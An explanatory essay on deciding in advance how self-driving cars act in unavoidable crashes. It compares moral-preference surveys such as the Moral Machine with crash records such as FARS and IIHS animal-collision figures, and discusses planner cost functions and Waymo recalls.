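# Using crash data rather than trolley-style surveys to decide what self-driving cars do when a collision cannot be avoided

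## The problem of choosing in advance how a car will crash

A self-driving car is driven by sensors and software instead of a person. Such a car will occasionally reach a point where some harm is likely whatever it does, and its builders have to decide beforehand what it will do. For example, a self-driving car is doing 55 miles an hour on a two-lane country road at night when a deer steps out too close for it to stop in time, and another car is coming the other way. It can brake hard in its lane and probably hit the deer, steer left into the oncoming lane, or steer right toward a ditch and a row of trees. Any of these might turn out fine, since the deer could jump clear, the oncoming driver could pull over, or the ditch could be shallow, but none is safe. A *forced-choice event* is a moment like this, in which every action open to the vehicle carries a real risk of harm to someone or something.

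A human driver facing an unavoidable collision has a second or so and acts mostly on reflex. The software has no more time, but its response depends on work that engineers finished long before. Goodall (2016) points out in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that instinct gives way to "logic encoded in software, sometimes programmed years before the crash". The vehicle's *specification* is the written statement of what it must do, in terms that engineers can program and test, and someone has to write the part that covers a deer in the road.

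A rule for unavoidable crashes goes into every car in the fleet, so a bad rule affects far more cars than one driver's bad reflex. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the fleet's total distance at more than 200 million miles, over which a situation that arises once in a million miles would have come up about 200 times.

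Something like this happened one day in May 2026, when seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless freeway operation had new software that changed the priorities, among other things. Rivers still counts eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Waymo then took its cars off freeways altogether.

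An operator can also choose in advance by keeping its cars out of a situation. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, reported in October 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m., mainly because the company is still trying to make sure they do not run over pets that are hard to see in the dark. Self-driving cars have already killed a duck in Austin and a cat in San Francisco (Landymore, 2026, *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*). But an operator that wants to offer rides on country roads at night can't avoid deer by limiting its hours, so it will need a rule for what its cars do when they encounter one.

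### The trolley problem

Much of the public argument about such rules took its examples from moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared this with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed, which appals most people even though it also trades one life for five. She explained the difference by arguing that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody either way and should injure the fewest, while the judge would injure one man to help others. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, then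 gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, who injures nobody by doing nothing. Thomson thought the bystander may still turn the trolley onto the one, although a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. She calls the question of why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not the Trolley Problem.

Foot knew that the certainty in the story was artificial. She remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. She set this uncertainty aside because she was testing a moral principle and wanted to see whether it held when the outcomes were certain.

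In early 2012 Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar at Stanford, replaced the tram with a car to argue that the design of automated vehicles does not always have a single right answer. Lin's essay *Here's a Terrible Idea*, published in *Wired* in August 2014, opened with a car that takes the wheel from a driver who is aiming at five people, and swerves into one person instead. By the end of that year, Smith recalled in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), journalists, regulators and academics were asking him "who to kill" more often than anything else. He thought the question overhyped. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation nevertheless included in its guidance for automated vehicles an item on how developers program them "to address conflict dilemmas on the road". A very large number of people also chose between groups of victims in similar cases in the Moral Machine,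 an online survey. Basl and Behrends later judged, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, that the programming of accident scenarios had dominated both public and academic discussion.

People in the industry mostly disliked the trolley framing. In *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*, published in January 2018, the self-driving-car executive Karl Iagnemma argued that a driver faces a real trolley problem only when three things coincide. The driver must notice the collision in time to consider alternatives, must have only one other path, which also ends in a fatal collision, and must still be able to steer into it. Iagnemma called the combination "vanishingly unlikely". Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, reports Lin's reply to this kind of objection before disagreeing with it. Lin held that trolley stories are useful because they isolate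 questions such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. He also held that programmers, unlike drivers, have time to get the answer right, so they bear more of the responsibility when it is wrong. The two positions are largely compatible, since Iagnemma is talking about how often the pure case occurs and Lin about what designers owe people if it does.

Roff's own objection concerns how the technology works. The bystander at the switch makes one choice knowing exactly what will follow, while an automated car's software makes a long series of small choices, and the consequences of each are uncertain.

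### How an automated driving system picks a path

The classical design is a pipeline, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes in four stages. Perception software uses sensor data to detect and classify the objects around the car and estimate where they are and how fast they are moving. Prediction software forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. Planning software generates a trajectory for the car, and control software turns that trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

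Newer systems merge many of these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, predicts what other road users will do, and generates trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer then checks those trajectories, and Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" against any that break a physical limit or a traffic law or risk a collision.

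In either design the software works with estimates. Goodall gives the example of a car whose system is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, puts the chance that she will run into the road at 70%, and is 98% certain that the blind spot is clear. Nobody can say whether the car should change lanes without deciding how bad each possible mistake would be. Waymo faced a similar problem during a flood in April 2026. On a road with a 40 mph limit, one of its cars, with nobody aboard, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and carried on. Waymo reported the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covered 3,791 vehicles, saying that a car "may slow but not stop" for a "potentially untraversable" lane. Somebody has to decide how sure the system must be that a road is impassable before the car stops on it, and whether 30%,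 for example, is enough.

The planner then looks for the path with the lowest total cost. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists distance, passenger comfort, safety, energy use and the probability of a collision as typical parts of that cost. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), recent planners focus on minimising risk but often define it as potential harm to the automated vehicle, so the total can omit danger to other people unless designers include it.

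A Google patent that Goodall discusses shows the bookkeeping. A car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent gives each bad event that might follow a magnitude and a probability, and multiplies them:

| What might go wrong | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
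| Hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Hit from behind in the left lane | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Interfering with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The four crash risks add up to 6.5. If the car is due to turn right at the light, the number assigned to the inconvenience of being in the wrong lane is several times that total. Goodall warns that these numbers are only examples and may not resemble any in use, but they show how an ordinary-looking number for a missed turn can determine how a car behaves around people.

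None of these designs has a separate module for dilemmas. The planner handles the deer on the dark road as it would a parked van, as an object that makes some paths score worse. Designers therefore settle what happens to the deer, and to the people in both cars, when they set the scoring rules and the limits that no path may break. Where the system learns to drive, they also settle it by choosing which behaviour to reward. Waymo trains its software partly by reinforcement learning, in which simulated driving earns rewards or penalties, and Roff points out that engineers have to specify what counts as right before a system can learn it. Much of this practice happens before the car meets a real emergency. Waymo (2026) shows its simulator, the Waymo World Model, generating a scene in which the car has to evade a vehicle coming the wrong way.

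### What is worse, and what is likely

The *expected harm* of an action is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all the outcomes. In the deer example, using invented numbers, hitting the deer counts as 1 and a crash that kills a person counts as 500, with everything else left out.

- Brake in lane: (0.70 × 1) + (0.001 × 500) = 1.2
- Swerve left: (0.10 × 1) + (0.02 × 500) = 10.1

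Braking scores better here, but that depends on the inputs. If the chance that the swerve kills someone is 0.002 instead of 0.02, the swerve scores 1.1 and narrowly wins. The swerve also wins under the original probabilities, by 12 to 14.5, if hitting the deer counts as 20 instead of 1, as it might for someone who cares a good deal about the animal. Enough crash reports could show whether the lower probability is justified, because it is a prediction. But no number of reports could show that counting the deer as 20 is mistaken, since that reflects a different view of what matters.

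Designers can look to two sources for guidance on these numbers. In a *moral preference survey*, researchers ask people which outcome of a described dilemma they prefer, usually stating the outcomes as certain. The answers are relevant to judging which outcome is worse. To estimate which outcome each action is likely to bring, designers can use *actuarial evidence*, the frequencies and severities of harm that analysts take from crash reports, hospital records and insurance claims. Severity involves both questions. Designers can learn from hospital records how often a head-on crash breaks a pelvis and how often it kills, but deciding how many broken pelvises are as bad as one death requires a value judgment.

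Predicting how much harm a crash will do is a separate question from deciding which outcome is acceptable. In an example from Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so software that only minimises harm will always hit that rider. Many people would find this unfair and might want the software to ignore helmets, even though the prediction is sound. Similarly, even if everyone in a survey agreed that a dead deer is better than a dead driver, the designer would still not know whether swerving at 55 miles an hour kills somebody one time in fifty or one time in five thousand.

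Whoever writes the specification works in roughly this order. They describe the event and list what the vehicle can physically do. For each action, they estimate how likely the various outcomes are, including any further crash after the initial impact or swerve. They decide how bad each outcome is and which facts about the people involved the software may not use. Then they compare the expected harms, check whether the answer changes when they vary the less certain estimates, and write it as a rule that engineers can program. Finally, they test the rule and monitor it in service, which can send them back to the first step, as Waymo found on the freeways.

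## What the public surveys asked, and what their answers can be used for

The largest survey about unavoidable crashes is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers from the MIT Media Lab and several universities opened in June 2016. Visitors saw two drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. In one the car stayed on course and in the other it swerved, and skulls marked the people or animals who would die. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the car kills three elderly people crossing against the signal if it stays on course, and its three passengers, one of them a boy, if it swerves. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million choices.

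The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned the potential victims: their species (human or pet), number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. The other three were whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the first six factors and one completely random. The other three factors varied at random throughout.

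Visitors could choose only between the two outcomes on the screen. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that they left out the options of slowing down and stopping safely so that visitors would face a difficult choice. As in Foot's tram example, the drawings also left no doubt about who would die.

### What the Moral Machine measured

Since several factors changed at once, the team needed a way to separate their influence, and used a method called conjoint analysis. They treated each side of each dilemma as one observation, scored 1 if the visitor spared those characters and 0 if not. They then compared the average score of, for example, young characters with that of old ones. The other factors varied at random, so they largely averaged out, and the team corrected for the places where they did not. Passengers can't jaywalk, for instance, so the team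 compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without crossing signals. The result for age was:

effect of age = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old) = 0.49

A visitor always spared exactly one side, so the two probabilities add up to 1. An effect of 0.49 means that visitors spared the younger characters about 74.5% of the time and the older ones about 25.5%. The effect of staying on course instead of swerving was only 0.06, which means that visitors chose to stay on course about 53% of the time and to swerve about 47%.

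Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, followed by the young over the old. They also moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally, and weakly preferred to spare women over men and pedestrians over passengers.

The team also used the random dilemmas to compare single characters with an ordinary adult. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. A character labelled "criminal" ranked below the dog and just above the cat, so the preference for humans over animals did not apply equally to every human character.

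A programmer can't simply copy these effects into a planner as weights, because their size depends partly on which pairs the site offered. It nearly always set young against old, or humans against pets, rather than like against like. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues estimate that giving like-against-like pairs an equal share would halve the effects of five factors, including species and age. The effect of number would stay the same, so it would probably overtake species as the strongest preference, even though the public's values hadn't changed. A designer can conclude from the data that people care about species, number and age, but not that a life counts 0.49 more if it is young.

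The visitors were also unusual. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The team reweighted the US answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education. This hardly changed the results, apart from the already weak preference about passengers and pedestrians. But the correction assumes that a 60-year-old woman who seeks out a game about car crashes has the same views as one who doesn't. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to take the data as "the final word on societal preferences".

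The team compared average preferences across the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters of countries. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consisted of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Respondents in the Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters, and those in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers.

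The differences between countries were mostly of degree. Awad and colleagues' country ranking shows a preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians in every country. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, they suggest that a rule disadvantaging jaywalkers might be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but "stir anger" in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The preference was milder in those three countries, but that is hardly evidence that the rule would anger people there.

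### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose what a car should do without having to consider whether they would ride in it. Three members of the team, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, had already studied that question in six online surveys of US residents in 2015, with 182 to 451 participants each. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) reports that 76% of people in the first survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and only 23% approved when it would save one.

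People were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy different cars on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to minimise deaths. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points between different algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for cars that other people would have and 33 for cars that participants would buy themselves.

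Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like other people to have cars that minimise casualties while keeping a self-protective one themselves. Governments often regulate in such situations, but the participants didn't like that either. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a rule requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

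The gap is large, and it appeared under several different questions. But hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car when participants said what they might buy, and the researchers cautioned that attitudes might change. Participants also had to imagine the certain death of a passenger. Someone who refuses to buy a car that will definitely kill a family member in a given situation may not object to one that gives a cyclist a little more room at a tiny additional risk to its occupants. The answers are also about buying a car, which robotaxi customers don't do when they hail a ride.

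### The case for asking the public

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, the Moral Machine's creators argue that experts should make the rules, but need to know what citizens prefer so that they can either follow those preferences or prepare to explain why they haven't. Experts who cannot agree might use public opinion as a tie-breaker, but the creators never proposed settling the matter by majority vote. In the manuscript of the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues also hoped that the experiment would encourage governments to hold proper public consultations. Other researchers favour combining laypeople's intuitions with expert judgment, which *Goodness behind a wheel*, a paper on moral judgment in traffic simulations, calls a "hybrid" method.

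Awad and colleagues use Germany as their main example. In 2017 an official ethics commission there gave human life priority over animal life, in agreement with the survey, but prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues don't claim the commission was wrong, but they predict a strong backlash when a car kills a child in such a dilemma, and say policymakers must be ready for it. This seems a sensible use of a survey, since a regulator who rejects the preference for sparing the young still needs to know that it exists.

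The 2020 article also answers the common objections to the method:

| Objection | Reply by Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Laypeople's answers may be biased or ill-informed. | Experts would still decide, but they should know what the public values. |
| Real crashes involve more than two options, and the results are uncertain. | Simple cases bring out general principles; realistic ones support only narrow conclusions. |
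| These situations almost never happen. | One such crash could have a huge effect on public trust, and similar trade-offs arise in ordinary driving. |
| People's stated preferences differ from what they do. | A car can follow people's considered judgment instead of their reflexes. |
| Talking about such crashes frightens people away. | The team tested this and found no sign of it. |

The philosopher John Harris, who called his response to the experiment "The Immoral Machine", is among those who question whether lay preferences should inform such policies at all. The reply in the first row answers this objection as long as surveys remain advisory, but not if a designer programs a car to follow the survey answers directly.

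The reply to the second objection is only half convincing. A psychologist who wants to know whether people care about age has good reason to hold everything else constant. But this removes the multiple possible paths, and the probability of each outcome, that a planner has to deal with. The team admits in a footnote that the responses alone are not enough to inform how cars are programmed.

The third objection resembles Iagnemma's complaint about how many things must coincide before a driver faces a true trolley problem. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas are extremely rare but give a more ordinary example. A car drives in the middle lane between a truck and a cyclist, and every extra inch it gives one of them shifts some risk onto the other. Over millions of miles, such choices affect who dies. Suppose that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would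 reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs result in 20 deaths, and we can't tell from crash statistics alone which is fairer. This is a good argument for asking people about risk, as some later surveys have done, but a weaker one for asking them about certain death. The team regards the Moral Machine data as only a starting point for such work.

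### An option to treat people equally

The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that some of the preferences arose because respondents had no option to treat people equally. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the opposite. The other group could also choose a car that treats men and women equally.

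In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group wanted men and women treated equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Sex was one of the weaker factors in the Moral Machine, where many others varied at the same time. When it was the only difference between the two options, nearly nine in ten people chose the same side. Because they had to choose, they may have used sex as a tie-breaker without wanting a car to act on it.

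In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. They suggested that an equally accurate third option would be a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, with 843 participants, where the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support remained high for ignoring sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), although 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number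 of people, to one that also considered who they were.

The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After finishing their dilemmas, 585,531 visitors had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common position for sex, fitness, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. The same was true of social status, even though these people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. For species, number, age and obeying the law, most people chose positions away from the midpoint. The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but they aren't a clean test, because each one started at a position the site had estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and some visitors may have stayed close to it.

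The two teams' results agree more than their argument suggests. Most people want a car to ignore sex, fitness and social status when a survey lets them say so. The teams disagree mainly about age, where the answers depend heavily on the wording. When Bigman and Gray offered a third option of treating young and old "equally", 77.3% chose it, compared with 61.1% when they described that option as ignoring personal features.

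The figure fell further when the researchers specified what the car would do. A car that is about to hit one of two people cannot carry out the instruction "treat them equally", so *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) replaced it with three rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. All 102 participants considered each rule in dilemmas about sex, status and age. They chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Across the three rules, 89.5% of answers were impartial on sex and 73.5% on status, but only 41.2% on age. In the other 58.8% of answers on age, participants chose to save the child.

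The study had only 102 participants, so its exact percentages aren't very reliable, but the argument behind it holds regardless of sample size. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing a victim but doesn't determine whom to choose. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a car that will kill a mother and her child if it continues, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Always staying on course is impartial but would kill both. The designer needs a second rule, such as saving as many people as possible, and then a third to choose between left and right.

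De Freitas and Cikara studied moral outrage instead of preference. Participants were outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular social group, even when it was not the group they favoured. Cars that chose at random caused less outrage. So a company might program its cars to follow the majority's forced choices and still offend most of the people who made them.

### Uncertain outcomes, quick decisions and simulators

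In the Moral Machine, the car could not brake because its brakes had failed. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) came closer to real driving in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*. In two studies with 1,638 participants, they asked what a car should do when people know only the probabilities of the consequences (risk) or not even those (uncertainty).

Participants tended to want the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop. According to the summary in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a paper about public expectations of self-driving cars, they preferred this as a default whether or not it produced the best result in the particular situation. Support for swerving was somewhat higher under uncertainty than under risk.

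This result is compatible with the Moral Machine's effect of 0.06 for staying on course, although the two look very different. In the Moral Machine, staying on course meant killing someone for certain at full speed. In the studies by Meder and colleagues, it came with hard braking and a chance that nobody would be hurt. Their result is more useful to someone writing a specification, because it concerns a choice that a working car can make.

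If people want the car to stay in its lane even when swerving would do less harm, a planner that minimises expected harm will sometimes swerve against their wishes. A designer could treat this preference as a mistake about the odds or as a sincere view that a car should not endanger people who were not already at risk, but the preference alone doesn't show which it is.

Other researchers have varied how badly people might be hurt. The experimental paper *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* describes the risk of injury to each party as critically important to people's decisions and mostly ignored in earlier experiments. The Moral Machine's main dilemmas contained only deaths, so its millions of answers can't help with a choice between a broken leg and a small chance of a fatal crash.

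Time to think may matter as well. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports two studies in which people chose between the lives of one passenger and one pedestrian. They were assigned to decide either intuitively or deliberately, and to take the view of the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In the first study, the car would hit the pedestrian unless it changed course. In the second, with 848 participants, it had to steer into the pedestrian to save the passenger. About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in each study. The share changed most among observers who deliberated, falling from 38.1% in the first study to 29.1% in the second.

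In the 2015 surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, only 23% approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian, whereas here about three quarters effectively did so when they had to choose. The samples and the questions differed, and approving of an act isn't the same as picking it from two bad options. Still, a company deciding whether to protect its passenger or a pedestrian could find support for either policy, depending on which survey it read.

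Some researchers use virtual reality instead of questionnaires, so that a participant sees the road and may have to steer. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of this work, recommends such experiments because they are closer to real situations, and quotes the view that an ethical system for a given context should rest on "human decisions made in the same context". Sütfeld and colleagues compared virtual reality with text-based surveys of traffic dilemmas. Awad and colleagues take the results of that comparison as a sign that the Moral Machine's findings also hold when the dilemmas are presented in other ways, though they want more tests.

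They also doubt that drivers' behaviour is the right standard. People in a simulator may act on impulse, and a programmer can do better by following what people would want after thinking it over "from the comfort of an armchair". This is reasonable for a question such as whether a person's sex should matter. But thinking carefully about a drawing doesn't teach anyone how a car behaves when it swerves at 55 miles an hour, and a simulator shows this only as accurately as it models the tyres and the road.

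### Whether people would give the same answer again

All of this assumes that people have settled preferences. The Moral Machine was poorly suited to checking this because it drew its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so a visitor was extremely unlikely to see the same one twice. Awad and colleagues did show that the average effects were similar from the first dilemma in a session to the thirteenth. This rules out a large drift in the average, but individuals could still have been inconsistent, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

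The strongest evidence of inconsistency comes from the answers on social status. The same visitors who favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas used a slider shortly afterwards to ask for equal treatment. In their exchange with Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues concede that different methods may bring out parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If so, asking millions more people the same question would make the averages more precise but no better as a guide to what anyone would endorse on reflection.

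Opinions may also have changed since the survey. Awad and colleagues described their data as a baseline from before self-driving cars were on the road, and expected that views might shift once the cars had killed identifiable people. Anyone using the Moral Machine in 2026 is relying on answers from 2016 and 2017, when driverless taxis were still hypothetical for nearly everyone who took part.

### What to take from the answers

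Someone writing a specification can reasonably take these things from the surveys:

- a rough ranking of some outcomes when everything else is equal, with people above pets and more deaths worse than fewer
- a list of features that most people want the car to ignore, including sex, fitness and social status, and a warning that they are divided about age
- advance notice of what may cause outrage, such as a car that selects its victims by social group or is designed to sacrifice its own passengers
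- a default that people find easy to accept, which is to stay in the lane and brake

They can't take these:

- the probability that braking or swerving will injure or kill somebody
- the amount of extra risk to a person that is acceptable in order to spare an animal, or to one person in order to spare another
- a scale for comparing injuries with deaths
- a value for a deer, since the only animals in the Moral Machine were dogs and cats

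The strong preference for humans over animals makes the second of these limits easy to miss. The site's species dilemmas always set equal numbers of people and pets against each other, and one side was certain to die. A visitor who thought a person was worth 25 dogs and one who thought a person was worth 500 would both have saved the people. In the invented deer example, a difference of that size was enough to change whether the car should brake or swerve.

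A car that follows the public's ranking will usually hit a deer if swerving would endanger a person, though the ranking doesn't measure how great that danger is. The philosopher Davnall (2019) supports the same action on engineering grounds, arguing that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving because of how tyres grip and how little the car can know in the moment. That argument would apply equally to a child in the road, where the survey preference for the young could favour swerving towards an adult.

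## How to read crash records, and what they leave out

A designer who wants to know how often braking or swerving kills somebody has to start with past crashes. Several US organisations collect data on these, but mostly for purposes other than comparing manoeuvres. An encounter with a deer can be recorded in three databases or in none, depending on what the car hit and how bad the injuries were.

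### The main sources

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has kept a census of fatal crashes on US roads, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), since 1975. According to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual, 1975-2023* (2025), a crash qualifies if it involved a motor vehicle on a road open to the public and somebody died within 30 days. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 36,297 such crashes and 39,254 deaths for that year. A census has no sampling error, but FARS can't show how often people survive a given kind of crash, because it leaves out crashes that everyone survived.

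NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) draws on the more than six million crashes that police write up each year. The *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (NHTSA, 2026) explains how staff select about 50,000 of these reports from 60 sites around the country. They deliberately oversample serious crashes. Crashes that kill or injure a pedestrian make up about 2.3% of all reported crashes but 9% of the target sample, so an analyst who doesn't apply the sampling weights will get badly wrong answers. The coders use only what the officer wrote. Unreported crashes are missing, and NHTSA believes that most of these involved only minor damage and no significant injury. Many collisions with deer probably fit that description.

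Police officers also have to judge injuries at the roadside, and CRSS has categories such as "suspected serious injury". Hospital records contain a diagnosis, but a doctor treating a broken pelvis has little reason to write down whether the driver braked or swerved. Researchers who need both have to match hospital records with police reports.

Insurers hear about many crashes that the police don't. FOX Weather's *Animal versus car collision deaths spike in fall* quotes the insurer State Farm's estimate of 1.4 million deer collisions over about a year in 2021 and 2022. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) puts police-reported crashes involving deer and other large animals at 350,000 in 2017. The years and definitions differ, but a fourfold gap suggests that most deer strikes are not reported to the police.

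According to FOX Weather, car insurers usually treat hitting an animal as a comprehensive claim, but swerving around it and hitting something else as a collision claim. A count of animal claims will therefore leave out drivers who swerved and hit a tree instead. State Farm warns that many serious crashes happen when drivers swerve to avoid deer. That may well be true, but a count of animal claims can't show how many.

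In-depth investigations are better for studying manoeuvres. For the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, documented in NHTSA's *NMVCCS Analytical User's Manual*, investigators went to crash scenes and tried to reconstruct what each driver had done. NHTSA now runs a Crash Investigation Sampling System alongside CRSS. These investigations are slow and expensive, so the samples are much smaller.

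In a naturalistic driving study, volunteers drive for months in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. These studies are the only source described here that records avoided collisions, such as when a driver swerves around a deer and continues home. Their weakness is that they record few fatal crashes. In 2024 there was one fatal crash for about every 91 million miles of US driving, so at that rate a study covering 30 million miles would record a third of a fatal crash on average.

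### The first harmful event and the most harmful event

Most of the confusion about animals in crash records comes from two FARS codes. The *first harmful event*, recorded once per crash, is the first thing that caused injury or damage. The *most harmful event*, recorded for each vehicle, is the thing that did the most harm. The NHTSA manual for FARS describes harmful events as "judgment calls" that analysts make from the police report.

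The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, uses both codes in its annual figures on animal collisions. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Collisions with fixed objects and animals* (2026) counts 210 deaths in crashes whose first harmful event was a collision with an animal. The most harmful event was also a collision with an animal for 133 of these deaths (63%), a rollover for 26 (12%), a collision with a fixed object such as a tree for 16 (8%), a collision with another moving vehicle for 16 (8%), and a fire or other event for the remaining 19.

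These 210 people died in crashes that began when a vehicle hit an animal. The table shows how an analyst would normally code five versions of the same encounter.

| What happened | First harmful event | Most harmful event | In the 210? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits the deer, which comes through the windscreen and kills the driver | Animal | Animal | Yes |
| The car hits the deer, leaves the road and hits a tree, which kills the driver | Animal | Tree | Yes |
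| The driver swerves, misses the deer and dies hitting a tree | Tree | Tree | No |
| The driver swerves, misses the deer and drives home | None | None | No |
| The driver brakes, hits the deer and drives home | Not in FARS | Not in FARS | No |

The third driver, who swerved around an animal and died hitting a fixed object, is the one a designer most needs to know about when considering a swerve, but the animal figures leave out that death. IIHS counts it among the 7,979 deaths in fixed-object crashes, along with those of people who fell asleep, drove too fast or drank. If 2.6% of those 7,979 deaths followed a swerve around an animal, they would equal the whole animal total. The 2.6% is not an estimate, because the IIHS figures don't show how many of these drivers were avoiding an animal.

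Every crash in the IIHS total includes hitting an animal, even in the 37% of deaths where that impact was not the most harmful event. Journalists tend to read that 37% as deaths from swerving. A FOX Weather article, which used an earlier edition of the figures and gave the 2021 total of 164 deaths, reported that 37% of deadly animal accidents "don't even occur from hitting the animal". It went straight on to say that swerving causes rollovers and collisions with trees and other cars.

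Some of the people in the 37% may have swerved and clipped the deer, but others may have hit it in their own lane and then lost control, as a motorcyclist easily could. The 63% might also include drivers who swerved and hit the animal anyway. Everyone who swerved, missed the deer and died is recorded elsewhere in the database. The 37% therefore can't serve as even an upper or lower limit on deaths from swerving.

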